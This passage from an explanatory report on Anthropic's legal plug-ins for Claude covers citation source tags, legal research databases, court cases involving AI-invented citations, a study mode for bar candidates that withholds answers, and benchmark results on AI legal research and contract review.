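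Anthropic's plug-ins tell Claude to label citations by origin, so that a lawyer can see which ones need the most checking.

| Tag | Where Claude got the citation | What the lawyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a research source, such as CourtListener | A connected database | Whether the case supports the point and is still good law |
| Web search | A page on the open web | The same, and whether the page reports the case correctly |
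| "Verify" | The model's memory | The same, and whether the case exists at all |

If the user hasn't connected any research tool, Claude should also put a note above the finished document warning that it hasn't verified the sources.

The plug-ins also forbid Claude to fill gaps silently. If the Kentucky lawyer's search finds several decisions upholding longer sentences and none reversing one, Claude should report that result and let the lawyer decide whether to widen the search or try another source. It shouldn't add a helpful case from memory as though it came from the database. The risk of inventing a case is high here because the lawyer has asked for one that may not exist.

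Like the stops in the Commercial Legal plug-in, the tags depend on Claude following instructions in a text file. If Claude overlooks an instruction or uses the wrong tag, the lawyer sees an ordinary-looking citation. A tag also describes only the citation, not the sentence around it. Anthropic goes too far when it writes in its repository that the connectors "are what make the cites trustworthy".

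Anthropic also writes there that every plug-in comes with research connectors already configured, but its own table of connectors doesn't support this. The table lists CourtListener for only four plug-ins (Legal Clinic, IP Legal, Litigation Legal and Law Student). It lists no case law source for Commercial Legal, Privacy Legal or Employment Legal, although employment rules vary a great deal between states. Users of those three plug-ins can add CourtListener from Claude's directory. Those who don't know to do this may find "verify" beside every case.

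### What each database holds, and who may use it

The six research sources differ in price and in the courts they cover. The table combines descriptions from Anthropic's announcement, access terms from its repository, and figures from the providers.

| Source | What it holds | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| CourtListener | Millions of US federal and state decisions, federal case files, recordings of appeal hearings, judges' financial disclosures | Anyone with a free account; heavier use requires a membership or commercial agreement |
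| CoCounsel Legal (Thomson Reuters) | Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, legal commentary, and the Practical Law guides | CoCounsel Legal subscribers whose connector is switched on |
| Midpage | US case law, with links from each answer to the decisions | No terms in Anthropic's announcement or repository |
| Trellis | Case files, rulings, verdicts and filings from US state trial courts | Trellis subscribers |
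| Descrybe | Primary law, with tools for checking quotations and how later courts treated a case | Users with their own Descrybe account |
| Legal Data Hunter | More than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions, including EU law and decisions of supreme and constitutional courts | No terms in Anthropic's announcement or repository |

Anthropic describes Descrybe's pricing slightly inconsistently. The repository marks it "customer subscription", while the announcement lists it among "free and low-cost tools" for the public. Both can be true if a subscription is cheap or has a free tier, but users should check the price before relying on it.

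The providers' sizes are hard to compare because Thomson Reuters counts documents (1.9 billion across Westlaw and Practical Law), while Free Law Project counts citations that CourtListener can recognise (more than 18 million). The column on contents is more useful to a lawyer. The Kentucky appeal depends on published federal decisions, which CourtListener has. Trellis would be better for finding out how a particular state trial judge usually rules on a motion, and a question about EU law would require Legal Data Hunter.

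Each Deep Research run in CoCounsel is also limited to three US jurisdictions, so a company comparing non-compete law in all 50 states would need at least 17 runs.

#### Did Claude users gain access to Westlaw?

News reports in May listed Westlaw among the services Claude could now use. The connector lets existing CoCounsel customers reach the service from inside Claude. Thomson Reuters has said that the connector gives no standalone access to its content, so a person who pays only for Claude gets nothing from Westlaw.

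The link requires a CoCounsel Legal subscription, according to Anthropic's repository, so a firm that pays only for Westlaw may not qualify. LawNext is less specific, describing the link as useful to people who already subscribe to "Westlaw or CoCounsel". Customers who qualify still can't browse Westlaw through Claude, because Claude receives CoCounsel's report instead.

CourtListener made a larger difference to people without a research subscription. beSpacific's *Anthropic just rolled out Claude for Legal* (2026) quotes law professor Seth Chandler, who wrote that CourtListener's free connector was "quietly routing around the Westlaw/Lexis duopoly". (Lexis is Westlaw's main competitor.) That description is fair for someone who needs to find and read federal decisions, but less convincing for a full research assignment. CourtListener is a collection of court records without Westlaw's editorial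 commentary, and Free Law Project is still building a tool to show whether a decision remains good law.

### What retrieval can't fix

CourtListener would have caught only some of the errors in the two filings. A citation check should have flagged the non-existent case in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. To catch the misquotation of the Bankruptcy Code, the lawyers would have needed to compare it with the official text of the statute. In the Concord case, Claude invented the title of a statistics article. A database of court records doesn't contain statistics journals, but opening the link and copying the title would have prevented the error.

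#### A real case that doesn't support the point

The imaginary Kentucky appeal follows a real one. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer, Steven Howe, who had drafted two briefs with CoCounsel. A federal trial court in Kentucky had appointed Howe to represent a man in a drug-trafficking case, and the Sixth Circuit let him stay on when his client appealed the longer sentence he received for a leading role in the crime. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court and had CoCounsel write a first draft, which Howe worked on for six hours and filed. The judges began to suspect AI use when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

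Every authority in the brief was real, but three quotations weren't in the cited sources, and the judges couldn't find similar wording anywhere else. The brief also misrepresented two decisions. It claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did cancel an increase, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved. The defendant in *Anthony* had admitted that he was a director and supervisor, so the case didn't help a client who disputed his role.

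The court removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and sent its opinion to the officials who handle lawyers' discipline. Howe had practised for 40 years without a disciplinary finding. His client had to wait for another lawyer to write new briefs. The court warned that lawyers need to understand a tool's weaknesses "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

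A tool that only checks whether cases exist would have passed both *Washington* and *Anthony*. A text search of the two opinions would have exposed the false quotations, and Descrybe's connector and Anthropic's later citation checker both offer this kind of comparison. The false account of *Washington* is harder to detect automatically because all the names and numbers are right, so someone has to read the decision to see who won. Claude can try first if it retrieves the whole opinion, but a lawyer who signs the brief has to read it too.

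*Farris* is weaker evidence about retrieval because the opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw while it wrote the draft or worked mainly from the uploaded documents. In addition, Howe's office acquired the product in August 2025, before Thomson Reuters released the version it rebuilt with Anthropic's technology. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

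#### A case that is no longer good law

A decision can be real, relevant and correctly quoted, but still useless because a higher court has overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, an index of how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Westlaw's citator is called KeyCite, and Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel draws on 1.4 billion KeyCite signals. Descrybe also offers a way to check how a case has been treated.

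CourtListener can show which later decisions cite a case, but not whether they follow, distinguish or reject it. Claude can retrieve those decisions and read them, but this takes time when hundreds of courts have cited the case, and the most important decision may be missing from the collection. Free Law Project was already planning a free citator when it launched the connector in May. In November, Hicks reported that the organisation was still building it and testing it on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, CourtListener users need another citator to check how later courts have treated a case.

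Charlotin's database also includes filings that cite outdated law. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a 2025 case in Colorado, a lawyer's filing contained four invented cases, four misrepresented ones and a law no longer in force. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. A citation check alone could have found the four invented cases but missed the other five errors.

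Some damaging mistakes involve no faulty citation. Hicks describes a test by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. In part of that test, the models could search CourtListener through its connector. A model can't determine from case law alone which concession will hurt the client, so a lawyer who knows the case has to judge the argument.

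#### A gap in the collection

Most US lawsuits begin in state courts, but the best free records cover federal courts. The federal courts keep their case files in one national system, PACER, while state records are scattered. CourtListener has opinions from state courts, and Free Law Project plans to add case files and filings from five states soon. It is also scanning printed decisions to complete its collection of American case law.

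Because of these gaps, Claude may find no decision on a point even when one exists. Likewise, a citation that CourtListener can't match may be invented, or it may refer to a real case outside the collection, so a lawyer should look elsewhere before accusing an opponent of making it up. The rule against filling gaps silently helps here only if Claude recognises that the results are incomplete. Ten decisions from one court can look like a complete answer even if the leading case is missing.

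Invented cases have also begun to enter the databases through real decisions, because when a judge lists a brief's false citations, the list becomes part of the official record. Editors at one legal database added a note to *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a 2025 decision from Tennessee, warning that it discusses citations that are wrong or don't exist. They kept the citations in the text but removed the links. A search for one of those case names can still return the real decision that mentions it, so Claude has to read enough of the decision to see that the judge called the case fake.

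## The study tool for law students and bar candidates

Anthropic's Law Student plug-in mostly asks questions and marks the replies, because bar candidates, unlike lawyers at work, can't use Claude in the exam. Anthropic's *Law Student Plugin* calls this "learning mode, not answer mode" and says the plug-in is for students from their first year of law school to the bar exam.

### Three kinds of bar exam

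Each US state licenses its own lawyers and decides which bar exam to give. The nonprofit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes most of the material. Candidates in July 2026 took one of three kinds of exam, according to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), which counts territories and the District of Columbia alongside the states.

| Exam | Who gave it in July 2026 | Format |
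|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), older version | 35 jurisdictions, including New York, Texas and Illinois | 200 multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks |
| NextGen UBE | 10 jurisdictions, including Maryland, Missouri and Washington | Three three-hour sessions over a day and a half |
| State exams | 11 jurisdictions, including California, Florida and Georgia | Varies; California combines five essays and a practical task with the same 200 multiple-choice questions |

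The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) is a six-hour test of 200 questions. The NextGen bar exam covers eight subjects, including contracts and evidence, and will add family law in July 2028, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Sample Questions*. It also tests seven practical skills, including client counselling and negotiation, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026).

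Thirteen more states will switch to NextGen in July 2027, and NCBE will give the older exam for the last time in February 2028. An Arizona candidate who fails the older exam in February 2027 will therefore face a different one in July. Candidates who study the wrong list of subjects can usually sit again, so Anthropic exaggerates when it calls this "the one mistake that isn't recoverable". But second attempts often fail. In New York in July, 76% of first-time candidates passed but only 25% of repeaters did, partly because repeaters tend to be weaker candidates.

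### A practice session

Suppose a candidate is preparing for the February 2027 bar exam in New York, which uses the older UBE and adds its own test of state law, the New York Law Exam. She has completed a setup interview about her classes, exam, weak subjects and how she likes to learn. Anthropic also asks for 10 to 20 study documents, such as outlines, graded essays and old exams.

When a bar candidate asks for practice, Claude loads her profile and study plan. Anthropic's *bar-prep-questions* (2026) requires Claude to know her state and type of exam before it generates anything, so Claude must ask if the profile doesn't give both.

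Claude also checks which body of rules to practise. The UBE tests general principles of law, which usually follow the majority rule, the one most states have adopted. A UBE score can count in more than one state. Missouri's highest court wanted that portability but also wanted applicants to learn Missouri law, so it ordered a separate tool to teach it, according to The Bar Examiner's *UBE Jurisdiction-Specific Components*. When a state tests its own law and that law differs from the majority rule, Claude asks whether to practise the majority rules, the state's rules or both.

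The New York candidate chooses both and asks for criminal law. Claude might then write this question:

*Dana is sitting in her car in a car park with the engine running when a stranger runs at her with a knife. She knows she could drive away unharmed. Instead, she shoots him dead. Can she claim self-defence?*

Under the majority rule, Dana can claim self-defence. She did nothing to provoke the attack, it was unlawful, and she reasonably believed that she was about to be killed. The majority rule gave her no duty to retreat before using deadly force, and it is the default rule on the UBE, according to MBE Tutorial (2026), a tutor's blog. New York follows the minority rule. A person there must retreat before using deadly force if she knows she can do so in complete safety, so Dana's defence fails. If the stranger had attacked Dana in her own home, both rules would have protected her, because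 New York wouldn't have required her to leave.

A candidate who answers "no" is right about New York law but would lose the mark on the UBE. In a mixed session, Claude labels each question with the rules being tested and has to explain any difference between the two sets of rules in its answer.

Anthropic lists evidence, professional responsibility, civil procedure and criminal law as examples of subjects where state rules differ, but not torts (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs). Virginia, which sets its own exam, generally denies compensation to an accident victim who was even slightly at fault, while most states only reduce the award. A Virginia candidate could practise torts without Claude asking which rule to use, although Claude should still explain the difference afterwards.

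Anthropic's *session* (2026) is a skill that has Claude ask a fixed number of questions, one at a time, and explain each answer before moving on. At the end, Claude reports the score, lists the weak topics and saves the results to the study plan. The skill offers multiple-choice questions, essays and flashcards. None of these formats includes a practice client interview or negotiation, so a NextGen candidate will need to practice those another way.

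The study plan gives weak subjects about twice as many hours as strong ones. If the candidate has 27 hours a week for seven subjects, two of them weak, each weak subject gets six hours and each of the others three. If she then keeps doing badly in criminal law and Claude moves it to the weak group, its share rises to about five and a half hours and every other subject loses a tenth of its time. Anthropic's *study-plan* makes this change for "consistently low scores" but sets no number of bad sessions.

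Claude also asks what else is in her week, because a lighter plan is better than one she can't keep up. If she has bought a commercial prep course, she must choose whether Claude's plan supplements or replaces it. She should build the plan before she starts practising, because otherwise Claude saves her scores in a separate file, and neither the session skill nor the planning skill includes an instruction to read that file later.

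If a candidate builds a study plan less than four weeks before the exam, Claude switches to a "cram mode" that concentrates on civil procedure, evidence, constitutional law and contracts, on the grounds that they have appeared most often. This is poor advice for the MBE, which has the same number of scored questions in each of its seven subjects.

### Why Claude withholds answers

Claude explains practice questions only after the student has tried them. In a Socratic drill, it describes a situation, asks for the legal result and answers each reply with another question, as many US law professors do in class. If the student says a defendant can claim self-defence because she was frightened, Claude shouldn't correct the student, but it might ask whether fear is enough, or what the law expects of someone who can leave safely.

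Under Anthropic's *socratic-drill* instructions, Claude should narrow the question when a student gets stuck. After several failed rounds, it should end the drill on that topic and send her back to her casebook without stating the rule. Anthropic's reason is that she might be working on a take-home exam, and the rule would give her the answer. But a short summary at the top of the same file has Claude "confirm or correct" a student who is genuinely stuck, so some students may still get the rule.

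The one exception is that if the student states a rule that contradicts her uploaded notes, Claude quotes the notes and asks which version is right.

For essays, Claude checks each part of a standard legal answer: the issue, the rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. Anthropic's *irac-practice* (2026) has Claude give the student a grade band, the three most important fixes and at most two example phrasings, but never a full model answer. After three or more sessions, Claude also points out recurring mistakes. In a separate skill for legal writing, Claude comments on the structure of a draft but refuses to rewrite any of it.

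Claude also flags its own doubts. "Verify" means a statement is probably right but needs checking, "uncertain" comes with a reason, and "gap" shows where an outline needs the student's class notes. Citations carry the same kind of source tags as in the other plug-ins. Anthropic tells students to trust a flag more than the absence of one, which is sensible because Claude can't flag a mistake it hasn't noticed.

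If a question seems to concern a real dispute, such as a friend's arrest or the student's own lease, Claude should stop and suggest a lawyer, legal aid or the school's clinic. It can still explain the general law. Anthropic lists real names, dates and specific dollar amounts as warning signs and says any one of them is enough. Exam questions are full of such details, so Claude could mistake a pasted exam question for a real case. Anthropic's own sample question for the Socratic drill involves a promise of $100. A student with a real problem could also get past this check by calling the people A and B.

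A student can still open ordinary Claude in another window and ask for the answer. Anthropic accepts this and advises students who want an answer or a draft to "use a different tool". The plug-in is useful mainly to students who want to practise and would rather not be able to get a finished answer just by asking.

### How well models answer bar questions

Claude writes both the practice questions and the explanations, and it can get either wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam. Legal scholars cautioned that the model might have memorised similar material in training, according to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026). Attorney AI Tools' *Can ChatGPT Pass the Bar Exam?* recounts a later analysis that put the result nearer the 68th percentile, because OpenAI's comparison group included many repeat candidates.

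Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (March 2026) reported results on 200 practice questions from NCBE. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 177 correctly (88.5%), compared with 184 for Gemini 3 Pro, 187 for ChatGPT 5.2 and all 200 for Descrybe's own product. Descrybe was advertising that product, and it acknowledged that any of the systems might have seen the questions in training. Claude has had several upgrades since, so its error rate is probably lower now.

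Students could easily mistake the wrong answers for good ones, because 49 of the three general models' 52 errors came with confident, well-organised reasoning. Descrybe concluded that comparing models was no reliable substitute for a correct first answer, but its figures also show that comparison can help. At least one model was wrong on 40 of the questions, but all three were wrong on only one. On the other 39, the models disagreed, so a student comparing their answers would have had reason to look up the rule.

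Long answers are harder. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on complete legal opinions for German public law exams. Claude Opus 5 came first with 76.4, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with 43.8. The median was 30.2. German public law differs greatly from the material on the US bar exam, but the spread of scores suggests that essays still separate models that might score similarly on multiple-choice questions. The judge in that test compared each answer with a reference solution. Claude has no such solution when it grades an essay on a question it has just invented, so a student should treat the grade band as a rough guide.

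California gave its own new bar exam in February 2025, and candidates criticised the quality of the multiple-choice questions, some of which AI had written. The state's supreme court ordered a return to the MBE, according to Daily Journal's *Six law schools record perfect bar pass rates in July*. The criticism covered the questions as a whole, so it doesn't prove the AI-written ones were worse. A student can reduce the risk of poor AI-written questions by uploading official practice questions, which Anthropic's setup interview asks for.

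### Does withholding answers improve learning?

No published study has tested the Law Student plug-in, so the evidence comes from other subjects and tools. The most direct comparison is an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey one of three things for maths practice: ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or just their books and notes. During practice, students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hints did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary GPT-4 group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, and the hints group scored about the same as them.

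A much larger trial did find a gain. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. They randomly chose which classes would start using AI tools immediately and which would wait a term, and compared exam results with those from earlier years. Scores on the exams, which students took without AI, rose by 0.32 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59.

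The instructors designed their own tools, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. In 19 classes, they built coaches that used Socratic questions. But the classes typically combined several tools, and the trial was too small to tell which helped. About half of the students who commented on what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation, so the extra questions may have mattered as much as withholding the answers. The classes were also mostly in applied science and mathematics, where a problem often has one right answer.

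*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, which the researchers defined as differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors used only two sets of written instructions, one for planning lessons and one for live tutoring, which is encouraging for a plug-in made of text files. The study shows that AI tutoring can work, but it leaves open the question of withholding.

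Law Student relies on written prompts, which may also be too weak to keep a model from giving answers away. One instructor in the university trial told Li and colleagues that the tool "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions" even after the instructor had changed the prompt several times. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) reports that prompts alone weren't enough, and that the tutor held back reliably only after its developers added a supervisor to the system.

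The same developers plan to compare three groups: students with no tutor, students whose tutor withholds answers and students whose tutor may explain them. All three groups would take a test without the tool two weeks later. The developers also want to measure how much frustration students will tolerate before abandoning a tutor that withholds answers, since they can easily switch to ordinary Claude.

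### School rules and law teachers' reactions

Anthropic warns students to check their school's honour code and the professor's policy before they use the plug-in on graded work. Many schools restrict or prohibit AI for such work, and the rules can differ between courses at the same school. Anthropic advises students who are unsure to ask the professor in writing.

A student can still break a course's AI rules even though the tool refuses to write essays. A professor who bans AI on a graded memo may well count comments on its structure as AI help, even if Claude wrote none of the text. The essay grader's example phrasings are riskier, because a student who copies one into graded work is submitting Claude's writing. Claude can't reliably tell a practice essay from a graded one, so the student has to keep the two separate.

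Seth Chandler, the law professor who praised the CourtListener connector, was just as enthusiastic about Law Student. In the post that beSpacific quoted, he praised its "summa cum laude portfolio of skills" but added that nothing in the release was finished. Other teachers have built their own tools. Thomson Reuters' *AI tools for law students* describes how a Professor Phillips tests each of her Socratic assistants before she lets students try it. She feeds it incorrect law to see whether it pushes back, then looks for every way it might give away an answer. Anyone who teaches with Law Student could run the same tests in an afternoon.

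Some teachers worry more about what students do with ordinary chatbots. The average MBE score fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, NCBE (2026) announced. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who follows bar results, said that students who take AI shortcuts may not be learning the basics, according to a Reuters report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. He cautioned that it was too early to tell and suggested that generous extra time on law school exams might also play a part. The two averages also cover different sets of jurisdictions, because ten had left the MBE for NextGen.

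## How accurate AI is at legal research and contract review

The best Claude models now give a completely correct answer to just over half of a demanding set of US legal research questions. In longer tasks, such as reviewing a folder of contracts, the strongest models meet more than nine in ten of the requirements but usually miss at least one. These results are for the models and, in some tests, their search tools, and nobody has published a test of the May plug-ins.

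### A legal research question and its marking

The closest public test of legal research with a connector is *Legal Research Bench*, a set of 413 questions about US law from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Fifteen practising attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience wrote and reviewed the questions (Drozdov, Chen et al., *Legal Research Bench*, 2026). Each question took about four hours of attorneys' time.

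In one of the published samples, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier for five years. The lease includes no warranty from the finance company and requires the haulier to pay whatever happens. Four months after delivery, both cooling systems fail. The manufacturer agrees to repair them under its own warranty but then goes bankrupt. The question is whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

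The answer to both questions is no. Virginia law treats this as a finance lease, in which the lessor supplies only the money. Once the haulier has accepted the trailers, it must keep paying even if they break. The haulier's warranty claim is against the bankrupt manufacturer, so it will probably recover little.

An answer counts as correct only if it meets all 12 criteria the attorneys wrote for this question and its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but failed because it missed one criterion. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria but failed because it cited nothing.

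This standard suits legal advice because a single missed exception can reverse the conclusion, but an answer that fails it may still be useful. About 41% of the failed answers Drozdov and colleagues recorded missed one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Most of the others lacked something less central, such as a particular statute, and a few met every criterion but had a faulty citation.

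OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marks the answers. On a sample of 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for the attorneys. On whole answers, it did about as well as the attorneys. It was slightly too strict, so the published scores may be a little low.

### How current models score

Vals AI ranks models on 208 questions that it keeps private. The table shows selected results from 5 November 2026, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages.

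| Model | Fully correct, out of 208 | Share | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 116 | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 115 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 105 | 50.5% | $23.61 | 112 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 48.1% | $13.66 | 93 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |
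| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 38.5% | $3.06 | 9 minutes |

The best Claude models now answer 35 more of these questions correctly than Opus 4.7, the model Anthropic used for the May release. The top three are effectively tied, because the standard error at that level is about 3.5 percentage points. Opus 5.5 took more than three times as long as Opus 5 and scored lower. The difference in scores could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model will do better at legal research. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days after this ranking.

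Accuracy varied widely between areas of law. Fable 5.1 correctly answered 80% of the health law questions, 63% of the business and commercial law questions, and only 32% of the family law questions. Some of these groups are small, with just 22 questions on family law, but that was also the hardest area for the models as a whole. The eight areas don't include employment or intellectual property, although Anthropic has a plug-in for each.

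AI models also do worse on questions that involve several conflicting authorities. Across 13 models, Drozdov and colleagues found that 20.4% of answers to these questions were fully correct, compared with 29.9% for other questions. A company comparing non-compete rules in several states would run into this problem.

#### OpenAI's 40% improvement

OpenAI used the same benchmark in September when it launched Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis. Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (2026) that Astra for Law scored 54.0% on 200 questions, while GPT-6 Astra with only web search scored 38.7%. The difference is 15.3 percentage points, which is the reported 40% gain relative to the lower score.

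The same result can sound larger or smaller depending on how it is presented. Astra for Law answered 108 of 200 questions correctly, about 31 more than the ordinary model. The share of answers with at least one fault fell by a quarter, from 61.3% to 46.0%. The ordinary model's score of 38.7% works out at 77.4 questions, so it is probably an average of several runs.

These 200 questions come from a set that Vals AI licenses to outside organisations, and differ from the 208 used for its ranking. A developer with access could adjust its product to suit them, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did. The 54.0% is close to the best Claude scores, but it doesn't show which company's system is better. OpenAI has since updated the product, and OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) calls the new version a top performer on the benchmark.

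#### The contribution of search

Models in this benchmark can search the web and CourtListener, read the pages they find and look up passages in them.

Drozdov and colleagues also had each model answer in a single attempt with no tools. Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7% on the full set of 413 questions. It still earned 63% of the marks, so its answers contained much of the law in outline but usually missed something they needed. The drop is partly due to the single attempt, because a model with tools can also work through a question in stages.

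Shorter tests can therefore give too favourable an impression. In October, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.6% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks that don't require a model to find the law. The same model scored 49.5% on the research questions.

Search tools help a great deal, but searching more often doesn't. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% right, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 and got 42.9% right. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and checking what they found.

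GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a case law database isn't enough either. It scored 39.4% in Vals AI's test with CourtListener and 38.7% in OpenAI's test with only web search. The gain from Astra for Law may therefore come more from its other sources or its instructions. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two tests used different questions and settings.

#### Comparison with lawyers

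No lawyers have taken Legal Research Bench, so a score of 55% doesn't show whether Claude is better or worse than a lawyer. The attorneys who checked the marking often disagreed on individual criteria, and a lawyer with limited time would probably fail many questions under the same strict rule.

An earlier study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, compared ChatGPT and three legal products, including Midpage, with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The AI products matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

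Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that the lawyers came from a US firm, had experience of research for clients and worked without generative AI. At least one large legal software company took part but kept its results private, so the published results may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. The models have since improved, but nobody has repeated the comparison with lawyers on the harder questions.

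### How small errors add up

Contract review involves many separate judgments, so a small error rate on each one can leave many reviews with at least one mistake. A reviewer who makes ten independent judgments, each with a 95% chance of being right, has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system for checking NDAs against a company's rules. Its test used 95 guidelines from one company's playbook, which gives an idea of how many judgments a real review can involve. The table shows the chance of a perfect review at different levels of accuracy.

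| Accuracy of each judgment | 10 judgments | 30 judgments | 95 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

AI errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so they aren't independent. Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the marks on Legal Research Bench, where a question has 9.4 criteria on average. If its errors had been independent, only around 23% of its answers would have met every criterion. The actual share was 42.9%, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer questions.

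Clustered errors can also make a bad review worse. If Claude treats the company as the seller when it is the buyer, it will compare every clause with the wrong playbook. A lawyer who finds an error in Claude's review of one clause should therefore be suspicious of the rest.

### Tests of contract review

The most demanding tests come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model receives a client's documents and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. One sample task is to find the clauses in the contracts of a company up for sale that would let a customer or supplier object to the new owner. Anthropic's Corporate Legal plug-in is for this kind of work.

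Harvey first tested the leading models on the Legal Agent Benchmark in May. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1% of the tasks (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). Each of its attempts took about 22 minutes and cost about $51.

Scores have risen since, but models still fail most tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% of 120 private tasks while meeting 93.6% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5 scores 17.8% in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on 19 November, passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria.

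The Claude models do surprisingly badly in that last test. Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.4% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% and the new Fable 5.2 only 5.0%. These scores don't show that Claude has become worse since July, because the evaluators used different software and different AI judges, and Vals AI warns against comparing its scores with Artificial Analysis' results. But within the November test, the newest Claude model scored below the other two, so a firm that switches models has reason to check its own contracts again.

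Strict marking also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, each of which had made its whole task impossible to pass. Vals AI found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes properly, which is a serious flaw in a test of redlining. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to faults in the test. Harvey's criteria also cover structure as well as law, so a report can fail without containing bad legal advice.

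Invented facts appear to account for a small share of the best systems' failures. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* gives a model no credit for a task if its work contains a serious hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at about three serious hallucinations per hundred tasks. Far more work fails because something is missing or wrong. Lawyers can't catch those failures by checking citations, because they have to know what the document should have contained.

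#### Judging a single clause

The benchmark in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) is closer to the work of Anthropic's Commercial Legal plug-in. A model reads one clause proposed by the other side under Japanese law, lists the risks for its client and suggests new wording. Each answer is scored against a checklist of three to six points from the official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of these points, and the specialised model the researchers trained covered about half as many.

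The score probably understates how useful Claude's answers were. Claude received no credit for sensible points that a good lawyer might raise but that aren't in the commentary. It also had no playbook, so it had to decide what mattered. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 marked its own answers, which may have raised its score. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using the plug-in in provisional mode.

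Older tests are mainly useful for showing how far the technology has come, and their scores are little guide to Claude's accuracy today, because better models have since replaced the ones tested. In early 2025, lawyers beat the AI tools at redlining, but the best tools did better at summarising documents and answering questions about them, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. *ContractEval* (2025) tested how well 19 models could find clauses in commercial contracts that create any of 41 kinds of legal risk. Models from companies such as OpenAI were more consistent than freely downloadable ones.

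Finding a clause is also easier than dealing with it. The liability cap in the software subscription example was easy to find but hard to correct.

### Why a kept edit may still be wrong

Microsoft has reported that users of its legal tool kept about seven in ten of the edits it suggested. This shows that lawyers found many of the edits acceptable, but it is much weaker evidence that the edits were correct.

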